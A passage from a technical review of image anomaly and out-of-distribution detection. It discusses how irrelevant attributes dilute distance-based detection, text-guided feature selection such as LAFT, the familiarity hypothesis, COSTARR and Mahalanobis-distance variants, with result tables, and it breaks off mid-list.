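The table compares three networks. The ImageNet features come from an unadapted ResNet-18 classifier. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, is a ResNet-50 trained on unlabeled images. CSI trains only on the normal images and learns to give altered copies of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar features.

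| Odd attribute | ImageNet, kNN | ImageNet, probe | DINO, kNN | DINO, probe | CSI, kNN | CSI, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D: elevation | 79.5% | 88.6% | 77.4% | 83.7% | 69.8% | 88.2% |
| Cars3D: azimuth | 89.2% | 98.0% | 91.1% | 97.3% | 73.1% | 93.6% |
| Cars3D: car model | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 91.7% | 86.5% |
| RaFD: head angle | 98.2% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
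| RaFD: identity | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| RaFD: expression | 57.2% | 82.3% | 60.0% | 89.2% | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| CelebA: hair colour | 56.9% | 84.5% | 58.5% | 87.1% | 50.2% | 80.9% |
| CelebA: hair style | 54.4% | 81.6% | 55.3% | 84.6% | 51.1% | 79.5% |
| CelebA: beard style | 57.6% | 91.5% | 60.6% | 94.2% | 50.8% | 87.8% |
| CelebA: average | 56.3% | 85.9% | 58.1% | 88.7% | 50.7% | 82.7% |

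With ImageNet features, kNN distance detected an unfamiliar person at 98.2% but an unfamiliar expression at only 57.2%. An unfamiliar person probably changes many features at once. An angry face differs from the same person's happy face mainly around the eyes and mouth, and a photograph of the happy face may be among the stored normal images.

On CelebA, the ImageNet features averaged 56.3% with kNN and 85.9% with the probe, much like the eyeglasses result with a face-recognition network. DINO improved both averages by two or three points, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. Fine-tuning on the normal images with PANDA's method left the kNN average at 56.8%.

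The features are part of the problem, along with the scoring rule, because even the probe reached only 82.3% on expressions with ImageNet features. The CelebA labels may also be partly at fault. The team built "hair style" by merging labels such as "receding hairline" and "wavy hair", and one person can have both.

A classifier trained on labelled anomalies should usually outperform a detector trained without them, so the gap alone doesn't show that irrelevant attributes are the cause. Reiss and colleagues therefore analyse a model in which only irrelevant attributes can cause a gap.

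### Why the edge over chance shrinks

Suppose an input has $d$ attributes, and that among normal inputs each follows an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Anomalies follow the same distribution, except that one attribute is shifted by $\Delta$. The detector knows the normal density exactly and flags inputs where it is low. This is the same as flagging inputs with a large squared distance from the mean, $Q = \lVert x \rVert^2$. The argument has four steps:

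1. For normal inputs, $Q$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, and for large $d$ it is roughly Gaussian. A threshold of $d + y\sqrt{2d}$ therefore flags a fixed share of normal inputs, the false positive rate (FPR). For a rate of 5%, $y = 1.645$.
2. For anomalies, the shifted attribute contributes $(x_1 + \Delta)^2 = x_1^2 + 2\Delta x_1 + \Delta^2$, where $x_1$ is its value before the shift. The mean of $Q$ rises to $d + \Delta^2$ and its variance to $2d + 4\Delta^2$. (The paper misprints the mean as $2d + \Delta^2$ when it states the distribution, but uses the correct value in the integral that follows.)
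3. The share of anomalies that the detector catches, the true positive rate (TPR), is then

$$\mathrm{TPR} \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{y\sqrt{2d} - \Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d + 4\Delta^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $u$.

4. For large $d$, this becomes

$$\mathrm{TPR} \approx \mathrm{FPR} + \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{4\pi d}}\,e^{-y^2/2}.$$

The last term is the detector's advantage over chance. It shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ because the odd attribute adds about $\Delta^2$ to the squared distance regardless of $d$, while the ordinary variation in that distance grows as $\sqrt{d}$.

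With $\Delta = 3$ and a false positive rate of 5%, a detector that uses one attribute flags values beyond ±1.96 and catches about 85% of anomalies. With 100 attributes, the formula in step 3 gives a detection rate of 18% (the exact distribution gives 16%). With 2,048, it gives 7%, barely more than the 5% of normal inputs flagged. A classifier given the shifted attribute and the direction of the shift would catch 91%, however many other attributes there were.

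*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* gives the example of detecting birds with unusually long beaks. Even a perfect network that could output any attribute on request would not help much, because the user doesn't know to ask for beak length. The paper concludes that a detector should use the smallest set of attributes that includes the odd one, and that no single pretrained representation can therefore suit every task.

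The theorem applies to an anomaly that is odd in one attribute. If instead 40 of 2,048 attributes shift by 3, they add 360 to a squared distance whose standard deviation is about 64, and detection is nearly perfect. This fits the strong results of kNN distance with new objects. In a protein experiment in the same paper, with human proteins as the normal data, kNN distance in a pretrained network's features also detected virus proteins with an AUROC of 98.7%.

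### Correlated features and unequal noise

The problem can remain even though real features are correlated and vary by different amounts. For Gaussian data, the Mahalanobis distance rescales the features into the independent, equally noisy attributes of the theorem. $\Delta$ then measures the shift relative to the normal variation in its direction. A crack moves the features in a direction where flawless bottles hardly vary, so $\Delta$ is large and detection can succeed even with hundreds of features. A change of expression may move them in directions where normal faces vary a lot, which would make $\Delta$ small.

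Euclidean distance, including the kNN version, does no such rescaling. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a "variance–discriminability mismatch", in which the directions with the most variance dominate the distance, but normal and unfamiliar inputs differ in directions with little variance. This mismatch can hide an odd attribute even when the input has few other attributes.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, examined the feature directions of many pretrained networks one at a time, with ImageNet as the normal data. Some networks came close to their best false positive rate with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of their directions. One network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best mainly with low-variance directions. The number of features in a network is therefore a poor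 guide to how many irrelevant attributes interfere with detection.

In the face and car results, DINO's ResNet-50 had a higher kNN score than the ResNet-18 on eight of the nine attributes, even though it has 2,048 features, four times as many. If every feature were an independent attribute and $\Delta$ stayed the same, its edge over chance should have been half the ResNet-18's. The networks differ in their training as well as their size, so this doesn't refute the theorem, but none of the image experiments vary the number of features while holding everything else fixed.

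ADBench, a benchmark for tabular data, comes closer to such a test by adding columns of noise to real datasets. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) reports that adding one noise column for every two real ones lowered the AUROC of unsupervised detectors by up to about 10%. In the theorem, 50% more attributes shrink the edge by 18%, which would lower an AUROC of 70% to about 66%. This predicted loss is in the same range as the measured losses, though the largest of those exceeded it.

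Some of the loss in the theorem comes from adding up all the attributes. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compare the sum of squares with a test that uses only the largest entry. If one of $p$ entries is shifted, reliable detection requires a shift of about $p^{1/4}$ with the sum of squares, but only about $\sqrt{2\log p}$ with the largest entry. For 2,048 entries, these thresholds are 6.7 and 3.9. With a shift of 5 and a 5% false-positive rate, the sum of squares detects about 11% of anomalies and the largest entry about 79%.

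But the largest entry helps only if the odd attribute mostly affects a single entry. If the network spreads the same shift evenly over 2,048 features, each moves by only 0.11 and the largest barely changes. The sum of squares is equally sensitive to a shift in any direction, and Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that it has the best worst-case performance against shifts of a given total size. A detector that must guard equally against every direction therefore cannot avoid the loss, and doing better requires knowing something about the anomaly.

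### Labels for the relevant attribute

Reiss and colleagues tested one way to supply that knowledge, which they call guidance. They reversed the earlier set-up, so that one value of an attribute was anomalous and all the others were normal. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network to classify the normal images by a chosen attribute, such as expression, and scored images by kNN distance in the resulting features. Fine-tuning used no anomalies but required labels for the normal images. In the last column, the labels were for a different attribute.

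| Odd attribute | No labels | Labels for the odd attribute | Labels for another attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D: elevation | 58.5% | 69.1% | 55.6% (azimuth) |
| Cars3D: azimuth | 82.4% | 84.1% | 70.3% (car model) |
| Cars3D: car model | 87.9% | 96.8% | 67.1% (azimuth) |
| RaFD: head angle | 97.7% | 100% | 99.8% (expression) |
| RaFD: identity | 97.5% | 99.9% | 72.8% (head angle) |
| RaFD: expression | 54.7% | 70.8% | 55.3% (identity) |
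| CelebA: hair colour | 50.1% | 58.6% | 54.2% (beard style) |
| CelebA: hair style | 51.4% | 55.5% | 52.4% (hair colour) |
| CelebA: beard style | 61.0% | 71.7% | 64.9% (hair style) |

Training on the right labels improved all nine results, while training on the wrong ones reduced performance most where the original features already worked well. For example, a network trained to recognise head angles lost much of its ability to detect an unfamiliar person. On CelebA, however, even the wrong labels gave slightly better results than no labels, perhaps because learning any facial attribute adapts an ImageNet network to faces.

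Reiss and colleagues compare this kind of guidance to reducing the representation to a single attribute ($d = 1$), but their results on expressions show little sign that the labels removed the irrelevant attributes. The right labels evidently added information about expressions, since they raised the probe's score from 82.2% to 97.9%. The kNN score rose by about the same amount, 16 points, so it stayed about 27 points below the probe's.

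### Describing the attribute in words

Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, remove the irrelevant attributes more directly. Their method, LAFT, uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions so that a picture and its description get similar feature vectors. To detect unusual hair colours, the user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a person with brown hair" for many possible colours. LAFT computes the differences between the text vectors and uses principal component analysis to find the main directions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ in which they differ. It then keeps only the part of each image vector $v$ that lies along these directions,

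$$v' = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \langle v, c_k\rangle\, c_k,$$

where $\langle v, c_k\rangle$ is the length of $v$ along the unit vector $c_k$. The detector scores $v'$ by its similarity to the nearest normal images.

The team tested LAFT on CelebA with blond people without glasses as the normal examples. When glasses were the anomaly, the detector had to accept dark-haired people without glasses, although it had seen none. The AUROC depended on how many directions LAFT kept:

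| Directions kept | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 32 | 64 | All (plain kNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 52.6% | 90.5% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 91.8% | 83.3% |
| Eyeglasses | 65.9% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 94.2% | 89.7% | 83.0% |

This is the clearest evidence for the trade-off on images, because the network and the scoring rule stay the same. Too few directions miss part of the attribute, and too many include information about other attributes. The best results come close to a linear probe, at 98.2% for hair colour and 99.7% for glasses. Choosing the best number of directions requires labelled anomalies, but every choice from 4 to 64 beat plain kNN.

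Larger networks still needed guidance. Across three CLIP models of increasing size, plain kNN fell from 83.0% to 81.0% and then 75.0% on glasses, while LAFT stayed at about 98%. The larger models still contained the information about glasses, but the distance reflected it less. Plain kNN did not decline in this way on hair colour.

The user doesn't have to foresee the anomaly. In a test with coloured digits, where red digits from 0 to 4 were normal, LAFT detected unfamiliar digits with an AUROC of 96.2% when the descriptions named only the normal digits, and 98.5% when they also named other digits. Without guidance the AUROC was 89.7%, and describing colours instead of digits lowered it to 51.2%. Naming what to ignore helped less than naming what matters. For photographs of birds, removing the background directions raised the AUROC from 82.3% to 84.8%, while keeping the bird directions raised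 it to 95.6%.

Other detectors that accept text make much less use of it. Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, told three of them to inspect one part of an object, such as the grey wire in a cable. They compared results when the normal images were all flawless with results when some had defects in other parts:

| Detector | Flawless images only | Defects elsewhere count as normal |
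|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 90.3% | 66.3% |
| LogSAD | 97.6% | 73.0% |
| AA-CLIP | 79.1% | 64.7% |

All three kept reacting to defects that the instruction told them to ignore. Samele and colleagues attribute this to designs that don't use the instruction to judge the whole image. They added a step to LogSAD that masks the other parts, and the drop in AUROC shrank from 24.6 to 8.5 points. But the masks often hid the defect as well, and both AUROCs were lower than before, at 73.6% and 65.1%. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) points to another reason text may have little effect. Some detectors train an extra network to match image features to fixed text vectors, and that network can compensate for changes in the vectors' direction.

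Some anomalies come from a combination of attributes rather than any single one. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the example of a runner, who is normal on a track but not on a highway. If a network merges the person and the setting into one vector, a normal combination and an anomalous one can get the same features, and then no choice of directions can separate them.

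### Choosing features without naming the anomaly

Someone who can't name the relevant attribute may still know what is irrelevant. *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2023) presents Stylist, a method that uses normal images from several environments, such as photographs and paintings of the same kinds of object. Stylist measures how much each feature's distribution differs between environments and drops the features that differ most.

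Keeping only 30% of the ResNet-18 features raised the AUROC of kNN distance from 79.8% to 85.1% on images of objects pasted onto landscapes. The gain was 1.3 points on satellite images and 0.2 points on a set of photographs, paintings and drawings, where detection was close to chance with or without this step. Each result uses the share of features that worked best on the test images.

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (De Santis, Leo and Brambilla, 2026) uses a language model to judge which differences between images are relevant. The method takes the difference between each image patch and its nearest match in PatchCore's memory, and trains a sparse autoencoder to express these differences as combinations of a few learned patterns. GPT-5.6 Sol views examples of each pattern and labels it as an anomaly, a distraction such as a change of lighting, or uncertain.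 The method then removes the distractions, amplifies the anomalies, and scores the patches again.

This raised PatchCore's average AUROC from 87.2% to 88.6% over 40 categories, mostly of manufactured products. On three other categories, photographed with real changes in lighting, position and background, the average rose from 60.7% to 66.0%. The method needs some labelled anomalies, typically about ten for each of the 40 categories and more for the other three. Choosing the patterns directly from those labels gave 88.1% on the 40 categories, so the language model's judgement added only half a point there.

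A linear probe given the same few labels averaged 78.7%, well below PatchCore's unguided distance. The probe was at a disadvantage because it used features averaged over the whole image. Still, a handful of labelled anomalies may not be enough for a probe to find the right direction, even though probes succeeded with plentiful labels in the experiments of Reiss and colleagues.

In some applications, people know enough about the task to choose the features themselves. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* describes a detector for security cameras that records only the type of object, its speed and people's poses. Another detector looks for missing parts in factory images by comparing histograms of the features, ignoring where each part lies. Scientific discovery is much harder, because nobody knows in advance which attribute will matter. As a smaller challenge of the same kind, the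 paper proposes finding the most anomalous image in ImageNet.

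## What a classifier's features do when the object is new: the familiarity hypothesis

A new object usually changes many features at once, which makes it easier to detect than a single odd attribute. In *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich (2021) presents a puzzle about why a classifier's features should react to new objects at all. The puzzle arose from counting stream insects, for which his group at Oregon State University had built a classifier that identified 54 kinds with about 90% accuracy. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and samples also contain leaves and small rocks. In 2011 the group estimated an error rate of about 20% for telling new kinds from known ones, which was too high for practical use.

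Simple scores computed from classifiers detect new classes fairly well, even though a classifier should in principle discard everything that doesn't help it choose among its known classes, including whatever makes a new insect distinctive.

### Missing features instead of new ones

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors built on a classifier's features work mainly because familiar features are missing from the image, and hardly at all because new features are present. If so, a detector can flag a new object even when the network has no representation of it.

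Their starting point is a score based on the logits. With $z_j$ for the activity of feature $j$ and $w_{kj}$ for its weight in class $k$, the logit and the anomaly score are

$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{kj} z_j, \qquad s(x) = -\max_k \ell_k.$$

Vaze and colleagues had found in 2021 that this score matches more elaborate detectors if the classifier is well trained.

Suppose the logit for "bird" is the sum of three features, which respond to wings, a beak and feathers. A photograph of a bird activates each of them at 3, so the logit is 9 and the feature vector has length $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$. A teapot, which the network has never seen, activates only the beak feature, at 1, because of its spout. The logit and the length of the vector both drop to 1. A detector can flag the teapot because these values are low, even though none of the features describes a teapot.

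Images of new classes tend to activate a trained network's features less strongly than images of known classes. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and found that images of the other four had much shorter feature vectors. Dietterich and Guyer found that, in a similar network, images of known classes had about 10 features with an activity above 1, while images of new classes had about 6. New classes had fewer active features at every activity threshold except the lowest.

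In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the six known classes formed clusters away from the centre, and most images of new classes lay in the middle. Measuring distance from a single overall mean would therefore fail to detect them.

### Blurring the object

The missing features might describe the background instead of the object. To check, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. They chose eight known classes, such as dogs and boats, and seven new ones, such as cats and sofas. Because PASCAL is small, they added about 295,000 matching ImageNet pictures to the training data.

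They then blurred the object in each photograph and left the background sharp. If a feature's activity changes, the feature must depend on the object. They sorted the features of each class by whether blurring lowered or raised their activity, and by whether their weight for the class was positive or negative. For each new image, they measured how much each feature lowered the highest logit compared with its average contribution in known images. These are the totals for the image with the lowest logit of all:

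| | Blurring lowers the activity | Blurring raises the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Positive weight | 6.23 | 0.05 |
| Negative weight | 0.13 | 1.11 |

The top left cell holds the familiar features of the class, and their absence accounts for 83% of the total. Most of the rest comes from features that are normally inactive when the object is present and count against the class when active. Across all 857 images of new objects, the familiar features caused nearly all the variation in the score.

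The four groups leave out features that blurring barely changes. A feature that responds to whiskers, for example, should be inactive in pictures of birds, blurred or not, so it belongs to none of the groups for "bird". If a cat activates that feature and lowers the bird logit, the totals don't include the effect. The experiment shows that missing features matter a great deal, but it probably underestimates the evidence that new objects provide against a class.

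### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer expected the highest logit to detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Each logit uses the features relevant to its class, whereas the distance weights features in the same way for every class. The AUROCs agreed:

| Known and new classes | Highest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 88.3% | 59.7% |
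| CIFAR-100, 10 and 10 | 75.7% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette, 6 and 4 | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 (easy) | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 and 1,000 (hard) | 73.2% | 51.5% |

This ranking does not hold for all networks. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) reports the reverse for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With ImageNet as the normal data, Mahalanobis distance averaged 87.2% over five sets of unfamiliar images, while the highest logit averaged 77.5%. The hypothesis could still be right, because an image that lacks a class's usual features also lies far from that class's mean, so the comparison tests the scoring rules better than it tests the hypothesis.

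The familiarity hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a familiar object will make it look new. Dietterich and Guyer used the blurred PASCAL objects as a stand-in for partly hidden ones. When the known objects were blurred, the AUROC for separating them from new objects fell from 67.1% to 54.0%.

They also predicted that training on additional classes would help by giving the network more informative features. With ten known CIFAR-100 classes and ten new ones, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, although the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. Many features became more specialised, and a few responded to less than 2% of the known images. This result is only weak support for the hypothesis, because better features would help under most other explanations too. It is consistent with the advantage of ImageNet features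 over those of networks trained on the normal data alone.

### The errors that follow

If a detector responds to missing features, it should make predictable mistakes. In the bird example, suppose it raises an alarm when the logit is below 5:

| Image | Wings | Beak | Feathers | Logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Correctly accepted |
| Teapot | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Correctly flagged |
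| Bird behind a branch | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | False alarm |
| Teapot beside a bird | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Missed |
| Bird-shaped kite | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Missed |

The blurring experiment supports the prediction that a partly hidden bird can cause a false alarm. Dietterich and Guyer did not test images with two objects, but the way the score is computed implies that it would miss a new object next to a bird, since the bird supplies all the familiar features. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately, which helps only if the program that locates objects also picks out the new one.

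The kite passes because it consists of familiar parts. Similarly, the new PASCAL objects that looked least new activated the familiar features of their predicted class more strongly than the average member of that class did. Dietterich and Guyer also expect that an attacker could easily hide a new object by altering the image slightly to raise one logit.

### How much the features contain

Before proposing the hypothesis, Dietterich's group asked whether a classifier's features hold enough information to separate new classes from known ones. Garrepalli (2022) gives the full results in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*. He trained a ResNet-34 on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and treated the rest as new. He then trained an oracle, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, on the features with labelled examples of the new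 classes. For an upper limit, he trained the network on all the classes before fitting the oracle. He also trained "hybrid" networks to reconstruct images as well as classify them.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, hybrid | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 77.6% | 78.7% | 71.7% | 72.4% |
| Oracle, network trained on known classes | 90.5% | 98.3% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
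| Oracle, network trained on all classes | 98.7% | 99.7% | 80.9% | 84.5% |

The highest logit left much of the information in the features unused. Adding a reconstruction term improved the oracle on CIFAR-10 by almost eight points but the real detector by only one. According to the talk, the group had tuned the term's weight on labelled test data. Garrepalli concludes that better scores should take priority over better representations. But no real detector could close the whole gap, because the oracle had already seen the new classes.

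Garrepalli had expected autoencoders to hold more useful information than classifiers, because naming one of $K$ classes takes only about $\log_2 K$ bits. But the reconstruction error of a plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 61% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98% on MNIST digits.

On CIFAR-100, the oracle scored only 80.9% even with a network trained on all the classes. Garrepalli suggests that when there are more known classes, a new class shares more features with them, and that these shared features can mask whatever is new, as in the kite example but on a larger scale. The networks also had a classification accuracy of only about 56%, so a better classifier might have separated the classes more clearly.

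### Is the feature vector always shorter?

If new objects have short feature vectors, length alone could serve as a score. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the length of the features from one block of layers. It chooses the block where the features of normal images are longest relative to those of artificial anomalies made from normal images, so it needs no real anomalies. According to the paper, unrecognisable or deliberately altered images can also activate features strongly.

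Large networks trained on ImageNet do not always follow the pattern. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that photographs from NINCO, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's categories, tend to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. PostMax, a recent detector, relies on this reversal by dividing the highest logit by the vector's length. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) finds no consistent rule, since lengths also differ between known classes.

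A long feature vector is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis. The teapot might strongly activate features that matter for cups and vases but have almost no weight for birds, which would make its vector long but leave its bird logit low. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a new object will have a short vector.

### Features that the predicted class ignores

Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis is that the weights in the output layer suppress useful evidence that an input is unfamiliar. If a feature has an activity of 5 and a weight of 0.01 for the predicted class, it adds only 0.05 to the logit, even if that activity is very unusual for the class. In one of their examples, 40 images of an ImageNet class had an average logit of 8.96, and the NINCO images most confidently mistaken for that class averaged 8.14.

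Their detector, COSTARR, uses the features both before and after weighting:

1. Find the class $m$ with the highest logit.
2. Multiply the feature vector $F$ entry by entry with the weights $W_m$ of that class.
3. Join $F$ and the weighted features into one long vector $C$.
4. Compare the direction of $C$ with that of $\mu_m$, the average of such vectors over correctly classified training images of the class.
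5. Multiply the result by the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

With $\lambda_m$ for the rescaled logit, the score is

$$S(x) = \lambda_m(x)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos\angle(C, \mu_m)\big),$$

where a high value means familiar. In the example above, the known images averaged 0.647 and the NINCO images 0.369.

The team tested five networks on four sets of unfamiliar images. They measured overall accuracy, which requires the detector to reject unfamiliar images and to accept and correctly name familiar ones. COSTARR beat PostMax in all 20 combinations, by 2.1 points on average. The smallest lead was 0.1 points, with a ConvNeXt V2, and the largest was 7.0 points, with a ResNet-50, both on NINCO.

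They also tested parts of the method separately. The results for NINCO use a measure that, like the AUROC, covers all thresholds, but also requires the correct class for familiar images:

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt V2 | Hiera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 62.5% | 73.5% | 70.6% |
| Weighted features only | 36.5% | 77.2% | 80.7% |
| Unweighted features only | 68.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Both kinds of features | 69.0% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
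| COSTARR (both, times the logit) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 81.2% |

Most of the improvement over the highest logit came from comparing the unweighted features with the class average. On Hiera, a recent transformer, this comparison alone accounted for 10.3 points of the 10.6-point improvement. This supports the claim that logits discard useful evidence, but it is much less clear that both kinds of features need to be combined.

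### Content that no feature explains

COSTARR can use only what the network has represented. Dietterich and Guyer think this limit probably applies to any features learned without the new classes. They compare it to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised seeing only vertical lines later ignored a horizontal rod. To address the problem, they suggest training a detector of generally "interesting" image content. A region that looks interesting but activates few learned features might contain a new object.

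Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try something similar. They use a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given input $x$ reduces to a single linear transformation. Its weights $\theta(x)$ have the same shape as the input and serve as an explanation of the output. Training pushes them to line up with the parts of the image that the network uses. The novelty score measures what remains unexplained,

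$$G(x) = 1 - \cos\angle(\theta(x), x),$$

and the detector adds it to an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance in feature space.

The combined score averaged 94.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 93.9% for the best earlier method. The paper reports an average of 95.3% for the new method, which does not match its eight results. The gain was larger for pairs of similar classes. With dogs as normal and wolves as the anomaly, adding the novelty score raised the detector's accuracy from 78% to 91%. For airplanes and rockets, accuracy stayed at 95%. On three benchmarks, adding the novelty score reduced missed anomalies by about 40%, with thresholds chosen using labelled anomalies. On the factory parts of MVTec AD, the method reached 89.3%, far below PatchCore's 99.1%.

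The user must also choose the layer at which to measure what is unexplained. Sivaprasad and Fritz measure it in the pixels for factory defects but at a late layer for similar classes. At a late layer, the score compares features the network has already computed, so it can't detect content that those features miss. The dog and wolf result is therefore closer to COSTARR's idea of recovering ignored features than to detecting wholly new content.

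### Networks trained without labels

The hypothesis concerns classifiers, but self-supervised networks can also produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of self-supervised network, SimCLR and SimSiam, on CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 photographs had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and CIFAR-100 photographs had much shorter ones. The same pattern appeared when the two datasets were swapped.

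They trace the effect to the training loss, which depends only on the direction of a vector $z$. Its gradient $g$ is therefore perpendicular to $z$, and by Pythagoras a training step of size $\gamma$ gives

$$\lVert z - \gamma g\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + \gamma^2\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

Each training step lengthens the vector, so kinds of image that appear often in training should end up with longer vectors. In practice, all images share the same weights, so vectors can also shrink. Vectors were also shorter for familiar images that human labellers disagreed about. A short vector can therefore mean that an image is ambiguous rather than new, which would cause false alarms.

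Evidence from video is less encouraging. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) tested a self-supervised network on 83 driving clips. The novelty score had an average precision of 0.29 and kNN distance had 0.30, compared with 0.24 for guessing. A classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.50. These figures are imprecise because there were so few clips, but they give no evidence that unusual driving scenes stand out in the features without training on labels.

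Oh and colleagues come closest to testing the hypothesis on a large scale. They used a sparse autoencoder to express a vision transformer's features as combinations of 7,680 patterns, with at most 128 active per image. Each ImageNet class had its own set of strongly active patterns. Unfamiliar images activated the patterns of the class they were mistaken for, but more weakly than real members of that class did. They hardly activated the patterns of other classes. This matches the hypothesis and shows why the images are mistaken for that class.

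Their detector compares only the proportions among a class's main patterns, so it treats an image that activates all of them at half strength as perfectly normal. It still reached an average AUROC of 87.3%, about the same as the Mahalanobis distance, and 89.2% with the self-supervised DINOv2. Oh and colleagues ran no other detector on DINOv2, so the higher figure may only reflect a better network. Their main analysis of weaker activation also used the ordinary transformer. The evidence for self-supervised features is therefore indirect, and repeating the PASCAL blurring experiment on DINOv2 would be a more direct test.

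## New categories at ImageNet scale: where the errors of feature distances come from

A detector for ImageNet has to treat a thousand labelled categories as normal. A new animal or tool usually resembles several of them, so its features can easily be close to familiar ones. Li and colleagues tested this setting with three sets of unfamiliar images. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces, such as striped ones, and iNaturalist contains plants and animals. The third set, ImageNet-OOD, is the hardest. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, and look like ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they show only categories that don't overlap in meaning with the normal thousand.

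Li and colleagues estimated how much of a detector's error comes from features that don't capture what is new about the object, and how much comes from a distance measure in which other variation outweighs that information.

### One mean for each class

Class labels let the detector compute a separate mean $\mu_k$ for each class $k$. It subtracts from every training vector the mean of its own class, and computes a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from what is left. The score of a feature vector $z$ is its squared distance from the nearest class mean:

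$$s(x) = \min_k M_k(z), \qquad M_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

Each class has only about a thousand training images, too few to estimate its own covariance matrix, so all the classes share one. The shared matrix is accurate for every class only if photographs of restaurants vary in exactly the same ways as photographs of beagles, which is unlikely.

The relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more Gaussian to all the normal data, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the squared distance $M_0(z)$ under that Gaussian from each $M_k(z)$. Suppose two equally common classes have means (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and each feature has variance 1 within a class. Over both classes together, the first feature has variance 10 and the second has variance 1. The second feature adds the same amount to both distances, so it cancels. For an image nearest the first class, the relative distance is $(z_1-3)^2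 - z_1^2/10$.

| Image | Features | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual member of the first class | (3, 3) | 9 | −0.9 |
| New category between the classes | (0, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Member of the first class with a defect | (3, 10) | 100 | −0.9 |

The plain distance gives the first two images the same score, while the relative distance separates them. But the relative distance misses the defect because it ignores any feature that doesn't distinguish the classes. It would be useless for inspecting a single type of bottle, since with one normal class the two distances it subtracts are identical and the result is always zero.

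The length of a feature vector strongly influences the plain Mahalanobis score, so unfamiliar images with short vectors, which the familiarity hypothesis predicts, could pass as normal. *Mahalanobis++* divides each vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. This also brings the features closer to the Gaussian distribution that the distance assumes.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the features with the classifier's output. It finds the main directions of variation in the normal features and measures the length $r(z)$ of the part of $z$ that lies outside them. A multiple of $r(z)$ then serves as the logit of an additional, "unfamiliar" class, and the score is the softmax probability of that class:

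$$s(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(z)}}{e^{\alpha r(z)} + \sum_k e^{\ell_k}},$$

where $\ell_k$ are the ordinary logits and $\alpha$ puts $r(z)$ on the same scale. An image gets a high score if its features leave the usual directions or if no class has a high logit.

### Missing information and irrelevant directions

Li and colleagues examined four networks trained on ImageNet: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. (The letters S, B, L and G stand for small, base, large and giant, and the number is the width of a patch in pixels.) For each network and each unfamiliar set, they compared three AUROCs:

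1. $A_M$ is the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on all the features.
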